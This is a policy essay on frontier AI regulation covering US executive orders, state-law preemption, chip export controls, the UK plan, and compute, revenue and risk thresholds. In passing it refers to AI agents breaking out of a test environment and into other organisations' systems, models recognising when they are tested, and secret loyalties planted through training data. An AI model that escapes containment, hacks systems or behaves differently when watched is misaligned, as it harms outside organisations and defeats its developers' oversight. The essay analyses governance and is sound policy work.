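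The plan is certainly insufficient, because an evaluation improves safety only if someone acts on a bad result, and the plan leaves that to the developer. It is harder to judge whether the plan makes the world more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams take fewer precautions the more they fear a rival winning, and a government that announces global dominance as its aim gives its rivals more reason to fear that it will win. But China was already competing, and the plan's research and screening measures would reduce some risks whoever is ahead.

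### Keeping chips from rivals

The Action Plan is much more forceful about foreign access to chips than about what American companies do with them. It proposes using location checks built into advanced chips to detect whether they are in "countries of concern", and monitoring buyers more closely where smuggling is likely. It would extend export controls on the main chipmaking machines to cover their component systems. For allies that supply what the United States withholds, it suggests secondary tariffs and a rule applying US controls to foreign products made with American technology.

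Export controls on chips could reduce catastrophic risk by limiting how many states and companies can train a dangerous model, or by giving American developers a longer lead in which to test their own models. But the plan does not require developers to use the lead for testing, and the controls do not stop an American company from training a dangerous model at home.

The administration has not applied the policy consistently. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia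 said it later halted H200 shipments to China.

The department tightened its rules in November 2026 to address a loophole that Chinese developers had used to rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of both parties want to go further and write chip restrictions into the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. A statute would be harder for a president to reverse than a licensing policy.

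### The dispute over state laws

The United States has no federal statute on frontier safety, so states have written most of the binding rules for American developers, including California's SB 53. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter, could therefore remove existing protection as well as prevent new rules. The Action Plan took a fairly mild position, recommending that agencies restrict AI funding for states with burdensome rules but not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

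In December 2025, the administration took a more aggressive approach to state AI laws with Executive Order 14365. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the order's main measures. A Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department identifies state laws that conflict with national policy and withholds certain broadband funds from the states that have them.

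The order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) makes three objections to state AI laws. It says that differing laws make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. It also says that some laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", and that some interfere with interstate commerce by regulating beyond the state's borders.

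Those reasons fit some laws better than others. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill on frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fell on those earning at least $500 million a year. Few start-ups are near that size, and reporting a safety incident does not bias a model. The concern about differing state rules does apply, but a federal law with the same duties would address it. HB 286 passed a House committee without dissent before it died in the Senate.

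In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard but did not propose comparable duties. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes the framework's proposals as nonbinding recommendations that prioritise child safety, free speech, innovation, workforce training and preemption. The framework also cautions against vague standards and open-ended liability. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises it as promoting innovation without new regulatory bodies. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that national security is among the framework's topics.

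Industry's case for preemption rests mainly on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The association also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Complying with so many laws is a heavy burden for a company selling hiring or medical software in every state, but that burden is a weaker argument against safety rules for a few very large developers.

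Opponents dispute the administration's legal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the view of Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), that a president cannot eliminate state laws by order. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict, but EPIC denies that the commission has this power. Pressure can still work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its AI act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits brought against it by the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

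Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 a House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed three years of preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers opposed such a freeze.

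Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which state laws survive if they protect the public more than the federal act does. A floor would let California make up for a weak federal law, but companies would still face some of the variation between states that they want to end. Lau and colleagues cite reporting that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes.

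### A month of voluntary access

In June 2026 the Trump administration created a federal process for examining models before release. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony in May because of concerns about a similar policy. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the signed version asks for a month of access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

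Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The aim is to let defenders, such as the operators of hospitals, banks and utilities, strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools.

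Under Section 3(c), agencies cannot treat the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, though Congress could still pass a licensing law.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) takes a favourable view of the order, saying that it is voluntary but builds significant institutions. A later law could make access compulsory, with the NSA's staff and tests available from the first day. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the danger. Outsiders also have trouble judging the arrangement, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the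 framework behind the order.

A benchmark of hacking ability would also miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at advising on pathogens. Because it measures what a model can do, it gives little information about whether the model would deceive its developer. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, so it could hardly have stopped the Hugging Face attack in July. Even a finished framework would probably have missed OpenAI's internal research model, because the access period counts back from a planned release. A developer can ask the NSA about a model still under development but is not required to.

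The order also tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This priority fits a criminal who directs an agent to break in better than it fits a developer whose agent does so without being told to. Three days later, Trump issued a memorandum on the government's own use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum calls for the most advanced models to be broadly available to national security staff and for the systems they adopt to be reliable, steerable and controllable. The second requirement is useful to the government as a buyer, but it does not cover models that agencies do not adopt.

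### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its text at length. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
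2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The Accord improves on the June order by covering biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattacks, and by applying during training, when a model can already do damage, as the Hugging Face attack shows. The clause about unintended hacking also comes closer to naming loss of control than any recommendation in the Action Plan.

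The audit clause is weaker than it looks. An auditor checks whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", so a developer with inadequate controls that work as designed could pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the board to share them with the government. The layers also don't require a company to stop training or withdraw a model after a bad report.

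Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no new legal requirements. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

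That summary is a little harsh. The signatories acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and they would find it awkward to deny this later. A public promise can also have legal consequences. California's suit against OpenAI already rests partly on the claim that the company misled people about the safety of its testing, and a company that signed the Accord and then ignored it might face a similar claim. But a prosecutor would have to discover the breach, probably after an accident, and a company that never signed would have broken no promise.

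### The United Kingdom's plan and its missing bill

The British government's main plan has similar priorities and a milder tone. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the government published in January 2025 and broadly accepted. Its 50 recommendations include a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity by 2030 and "AI growth zones" with faster planning approval. Regulators would have to report every year on how they had enabled growth through AI. Clifford considers Britain's light regulation an advantage worth keeping. A year later, a government progress report tracked delivery of the recommendations, which is a fair way to assess a growth plan but provides little information about safety.

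The plan addresses severe risk mainly by supporting the AI Safety Institute, a government research body founded in 2023. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute tests frontier models, in some cases before release, for abilities that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It also researches how to keep AI systems under control. This work gives the British government expertise that few others have. But the institute depends on developers for access and has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release.

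Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to fill that gap with binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By September 2026 the government still had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

### Silence and refusal

None of these plans obliges a developer to admit an outside examiner, and none creates a power to stop a model. The US government did make Anthropic suspend access to two models in June 2026, but it did so outside the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. By themselves, the plans perform as follows on the six tests:

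| Plan | Names the hazard | Reaches where it arises | Binds developers | Independent check | Can stop a system | Holds across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Action Plan | Weapons and cyberattacks | If companies volunteer | No | If companies volunteer | No | Partly, through chip controls |
| March 2026 framework | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyberattacks only | If companies volunteer, mainly before release | No | If companies volunteer | No | No |
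| White House Accord | Weapons, cyberattacks and unintended hacking | If companies keep their word | No | If companies keep their word | No | No |
| UK plan, with the AI Security Institute | Mainly through the institute | If companies volunteer | No | If companies volunteer | No | No |

The British and American plans get similar results for different reasons. Clifford's plan contains little about duties for developers, but the government could pass its promised bill without abandoning anything important in the plan, so the problem in Britain is delay. The Trump administration has considered mandatory rules and rejected them, so its reasons need an answer.

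Its main reason is that bureaucracy would stifle the technology at an early stage. That argument was more persuasive in July 2025 than it is now, after a year in which agents from several developers broke into other organisations' systems. Cooperation also has practical advantages. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to set up a testing process, while Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. Companies may also share more with officials who cannot punish them. These are good reasons to begin with a voluntary scheme, but such a scheme cannot bind a developer that refuses to join or leaves when a test becomes inconvenient.

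The administration's policy also affects what states can do. The federal government has used lawsuits, funding conditions and direct lobbying against state AI laws while offering no binding federal duty in their place. A growth plan that only omitted catastrophe would have left states such as California and Utah free to act. AP reports that members of Congress still disagree about whether federal rules should override state rules.

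## Which AI systems and companies should the rules reach?

A binding law must define whom it covers more precisely than a voluntary scheme does, because companies can't opt out and those near the threshold will hire lawyers to contest it. Ideally, the law would cover every developer whose models could cause a catastrophe and exempt the thousands of firms whose software could not. Nobody can observe the risk of catastrophe directly, so legislators instead use a system's purpose, the amount of computation that went into it, its performance in tests, or the size of its developer.

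### Sorting systems by use

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known example of risk-based regulation, in which the rules get stricter as the risk from a system or its use rises. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It classes other uses as "high-risk", including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and the safe operation of power and water supplies. Suppliers of systems for these uses must manage the risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and suppliers of spam filters have almost no duties under the Act.

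This approach suits a hiring tool. The supplier knows that employers will use it to rank applicants, and can test whether it marks down women or older people. A similar program that ranked holiday photographs would be harmless, so the use determines most of the risk.

A general-purpose model has no single use to test. It might rank job applicants for one customer and advise another on growing a pathogen, and the second customer will not tell a regulator what the model is for. Rules based on use are even less suited to loss of control, because an agent that escapes from a test environment can do damage before anyone has put it to use.

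The Act therefore has a separate tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and whose harms could spread widely through society. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this tier, using evidence such as test results and the number of users. It can change the threshold as the technology improves.

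In 2026 the EU postponed part of the Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

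The postponement left the duties for general-purpose models in force. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. This limits how much the delay matters for catastrophic risk, though the delayed rules include those for AI that helps run power and water supplies.

### Counting operations and dollars

Legislators like training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. When a state agency reviews the definitions in California's SB 53 each year, it must likewise consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether other people can verify the answer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

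A standard rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or part of a word. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported nearly the same figure, 3.8 × 10²⁵, for the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. This much compute is well over the EU's threshold but only about a third of SB 53's 10²⁶, so the model falls under the EU's systemic-risk tier but not the California law. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold.

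American laws and bills usually combine compute with the size of the company. SB 53 puts basic duties on any "frontier developer" that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, or starts to, and reserves the heavier ones for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have adopted thresholds that the law firm Latham & Watkins calls "materially identical". The main bills in Congress differ more:

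| Law or bill | Status | Training compute | Size of company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | No threshold |
| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million annual revenue for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | "Large": over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
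| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | "Very large models" | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bills in both chambers | At least 10²⁵ FLOP, adjusted yearly | No threshold |

Anthropic's figures come from a policy framework it published in June 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft bill as a legislative version of that framework.

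A size test that requires both revenue and spending covers fewer companies than one that requires either. Suppose a laboratory has rich investors, spends $2 billion a year on research and has not yet sold anything. It would meet Anthropic's size test through its spending alone. Under the three state laws it would have only the basic duties, because it has no revenue. It also would not count as "large" under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which requires both revenue and spending. Yet such a laboratory also faces no pressure from customers.

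New York's original RAISE Act handled this case better. It defined a large developer by its spending on compute, with a threshold of $100 million across all its frontier models. The amendments of March 2026 replaced this with California's revenue test, which narrows the group of companies with additional obligations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The change makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but the laboratory with no sales no longer has those additional obligations.

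Revenue is easy to check and shows whether a company can afford a safety team, but it is a poor measure of danger. SB 53 counts revenue from any source, including the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a retailer that trained one large model to answer customers' questions could have the heavier duties while a much more capable laboratory with less revenue did not. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that opponents of the Illinois bill also argued that the $500 million threshold may become less relevant as AI companies grow.

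### How a dangerous model can fall below the threshold

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The plausible range is 5 to 14 months per halving, so this tenfold reduction could take from about a year and a half to four years.

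Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. To regulate only the frontier, legislators should therefore keep raising the threshold, but they should keep lowering it if they want to regulate every model above a certain level of danger.

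The FRONTIER Act requires its regulator to set thresholds that include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. But the regulator may only raise the thresholds. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP dangerous, the regulator could not lower the compute threshold to cover it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, is more flexible. A new cabinet secretary would adjust its threshold annually, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

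A model's design can also keep its compute low. Many developers now build models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that its model had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of California's. DeepSeek claimed that the model performed comparably to the leading closed models of the time.

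Training done after the initial run poses a separate problem for compute thresholds. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from this later stage, when developers refine a model for particular tasks. SB 53 counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But it counts every operation equally, and a fairly small amount of well-chosen training might turn a model that knows about hacking into an agent that can do it.

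No threshold in the table counts the computation used to run a model. Bengio and colleagues report especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer. A customer who pays for more of these steps gets a more capable system with the same training compute. The number of copies also matters, but training thresholds don't count it. Training compute is the same whether one agent works alone or 1,200 exchange messages, as they did before and during the Hugging Face attack.

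Distillation is probably the hardest gap to close. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large one, which can pass on much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of California's threshold. The EU narrows the gap a little by counting the computation used to generate artificial training data, but the student's developer does not have to include the computation used to train the large model.

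New York tried to cover distilled models. An earlier text from the New York State Senate counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The version that the governor first signed covered distilled models with compute costs above $5 million, as JD Supra reports, but the definition in the amended New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not mention them. The loss is limited because the original law's main duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent $100 million on frontier models. A small company that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have escaped those duties anyway.

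### Small firms and foreign developers

Opponents of the Illinois bill argued that small companies could fall under the definition of a frontier developer by adapting a large open-source model, WTTW News reports. This is unlikely under the California and New York laws, because a developer must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that New York's law does not cover companies that only use others' models or build applications on them.

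An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is less explicit about whose compute counts. Legislators could clarify this in one sentence. The European Commission's guidelines, for example, treat a company that modifies another company's model as the model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

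However, rules designed to avoid covering small companies by accident can also miss dangerous models. A skilled team could remove an open model's safeguards and train it to plan cyberattacks, using far too little compute to count as a frontier developer. This could happen even if the original developer had complied with every duty before release. SB 53's findings acknowledge part of this problem, stating that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

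Foreign developers are easier to cover, at least in the text of a law. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Crowell & Moring reads the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. The EU Act likewise applies to companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based.

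A foreign company that wants American or European customers has a reason to comply, but one that publishes its model's weights online and has no office, staff or assets in the country has much less reason to. A court could fine it and never collect, and people would already have downloaded the model. California's rules would not have applied to DeepSeek-V3 anyway, because the model was far below the threshold.

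### Measuring the danger directly

If compute and revenue are poor proxies for danger, a law could test for dangerous capabilities directly. The strict rules might apply to any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen or take over a well-defended computer network. They would apply however the model was built, so they would cover distilled models, efficient models and models from tiny companies with these capabilities. Executive Order 14409's benchmark takes this approach, but only for hacking.

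The main drawback of a pure capability rule is timing. A developer cannot test a model before training it, so the rule cannot identify in advance which developers will need to prepare. An agent may also become able to do harm during training, before anyone measures its abilities. Even then, tests can miss abilities, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and careless testers may not ask the right questions. Developers have a strong incentive to be careless if a low score would exempt them from regulation.

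Vague definitions are another danger. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, uses compute to decide which "advanced" systems it would pause, but defines the superintelligence it would ban permanently by capability. The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could do so after easy modification. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. If "match" and "broad range" are read literally, some models already on sale might qualify, though the sponsors presumably have something more powerful in mind. The definition needs to be clear because the bill would send some violators to prison for up to 20 years.

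Compute thresholds and capability tests work better together. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but argues that it should not determine which precautions a developer has to take. Compute is easy to measure early, so it would determine who has to test, and any further requirements would depend on the test results. The EU's arrangement is fairly close to this. Its weakness is that the Commission would have to notice a dangerous model below 10²⁵ FLOP before it could designate it.

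### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later helped write the US AI Action Plan, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should mainly regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than the models themselves. It could identify these companies by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. A regulator would then examine how the whole company manages risk, much as bank supervisors already examine a bank's controls and reserves as well as its individual loans.

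The incidents of 2026 support this view. The Hugging Face attack depended on what the model could do, but also on OpenAI's own practices, such as how it had isolated its test environment, who was watching the alerts and whether one team told another about the warning signs in May. The same model with better containment might have harmed nobody. Most of the protection against a secret loyalty would also have to come from company-wide practices, such as controlling who can alter training data and ensuring that no small group can do so unobserved.

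Regulating the company also avoids many disputes about which model counts. A large developer has dozens of experimental versions, some distilled from others and some that it will never release. Under SB 53, each is a frontier model only if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, however large the company's revenue. A company-wide duty would cover them all. The EU Act is unclear about unreleased models, because its duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market, but a recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

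A high spending threshold would usually benefit universities and start-ups too. Most universities would fall below it and need no exemption, whereas New York has to exempt academic research explicitly.

The strongest objection to regulating only the largest companies is that smaller ones may also build dangerous systems. Size was a good guide to danger when only giant companies could train the best models, but efficiency gains and distillation make it a worse guide every year. A rule for companies that spend at least $1 billion would miss a team that matched last year's best models for $20 million. That team may also be less careful than a large developer because it has fewer security staff and less to lose.

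Companies can also stay under a financial threshold by moving their riskiest research into a separate firm, or by reporting the cost of training as something other than research. The FRONTIER Act addresses both methods by combining the figures of affiliated companies and counting all spending on AI development, however it is classified. A partner with separate owners could still fall outside the Act, especially if the larger company gives it access to chips instead of money.

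Financial measures also rely on past figures. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue passed $500 million in early 2026 would not become a large developer until 2027. The FRONTIER Act would cover a growing company sooner because it calculates spending every month over the previous 36 months, but a new laboratory could still train a dangerous model before it had spent $1 billion.

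These objections justify a second way to bring developers under the rules, but they don't defeat the case for regulating companies. A law could put company-wide duties on any developer that spends above a threshold, whether or not it has revenue. It could also cover newcomers that start a training run using an unusually large amount of compute. An agency could add a smaller developer if tests showed that its model had specified dangerous abilities. The developer could appeal quickly to a court, so that officials could not use this power against any start-up they disliked. These rules would cover perhaps a dozen companies at first.

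California's law covers new developers that use enough compute, but its heavier duties depend on revenue rather than spending, and no state agency can add a smaller developer on its own. If a small company's model turns out to be dangerous, the Department of Technology can recommend a new definition in its annual report for the legislature to debate, but the model's weights may have been online for a year by then.

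## How much risk is acceptable, and who must prove it?

A policy that limits risk needs a risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the probability and size of the harm that a developer may accept. Without one, a law can cover every dangerous developer and still let each of them take any risk it likes. Suppose a law requires only that developers disclose their risk assessments. A developer that estimates its next model has a 2% chance of causing a million deaths can comply fully by publishing the estimate, then release the model anyway. Disclosure has some force because customers, journalists and legislators can object to what they read, but the company still makes the decision.

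### What a threshold can measure

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute thresholds, which serve only as a first filter, from capability and risk thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be, for example a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and their commitments also let them define a threshold by the safeguards in place. Such a threshold might allow a release only if skilled testers fail to get past the model's refusals in 200 hours.

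Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but the likelihood of harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator or company first choose an acceptable level of risk, then map the path from the model to the harm, and finally look for the capability at which the risk would exceed that level.

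Suppose ten groups a year try to start an epidemic, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, and a new model would raise each group's chance to 1 in 1,000. The annual risk would go from 0.01% to about 1%. If the limit allows an increase of 0.1 percentage points, the developer may release a model with this ability only if its safeguards keep at least nine of the ten groups from using it. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

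Setting the risk limit before estimating the risk helps because a company that already has an estimate has a strong incentive to call it acceptable. But a limit also gives the company a reason to produce a lower estimate. One remedy is to have different outside assessors each estimate one step on the path to harm. Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help set them. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is too much.

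### What other industries accept

Regulators of older technologies have already made this decision. Koessler and colleagues collected these limits, some of them from an earlier survey:

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
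| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The aviation limit amounts to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Many industries also have a middle zone, in which the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" by adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics find this rule vague and blame it for excessive caution.

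A 1% annual chance of human extinction would expose everyone on Earth to a risk 100 times higher than the level British nuclear regulators call unacceptable. Larger benefits can justify a looser limit, and in Jones's models, which count longer lives among the benefits, the acceptable risk is much higher than any figure in the table. Still, a gap this wide needs a public defence. Most regulators copied their limits from other industries, but AI regulators have no obvious industry to copy from. The maritime regulators who weighed harms against benefits measured the benefits by company revenue, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

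### Why separate limits add up

Suppose five developers each accept an independent 1% chance of catastrophe per year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To hold that total to 1%, each developer would have to stay below about 0.02% per year. If the developers instead shared the same flaws and always failed in the same year, a 1% annual risk would produce a ten-year total of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

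US rocket regulators had a similar problem with hazards instead of companies. They used to limit the risk from each of three launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. An AI regulator could likewise set one national limit and divide it among developers, though each new developer would reduce the others' shares.

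For a danger that already exists, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit only the risk that a model adds. But a developer might count its competitors' future models as part of the existing danger. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

### Three burdens of proof

Someone must also show whether a model's risk is within the limit. When the evidence is too weak to settle the question, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

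The law may require the state to show that a model is dangerous. This protects companies from officials who act on a hunch, but a company knows far more about its model than the state does. Officials, however, know more about likely attackers and society's weak points.

Alternatively, the developer may have to show that its model is safe enough, as a drug company must before it sells a new medicine. A licensing system for the most capable models would normally work this way. The party with the best access to the model then has to supply the evidence, but a harmless model may stay off the market because nobody can answer a question about its safety.

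The lightest burden requires a developer only to follow its own safety framework. The state can act if the developer violates that framework, but the developer doesn't have to prove much if the framework contains few commitments.

| Law or bill | Limit on risk | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act, as amended | None; developers choose their own thresholds | Developer follows its own framework |
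| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | Developers choose their own criteria | Developer justifies to the Commission why the risk is acceptable |
| FRONTIER Act | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | All three, depending on the developer's size and the urgency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence at all | No proof of safety would be enough |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | None |

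The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped this ban.

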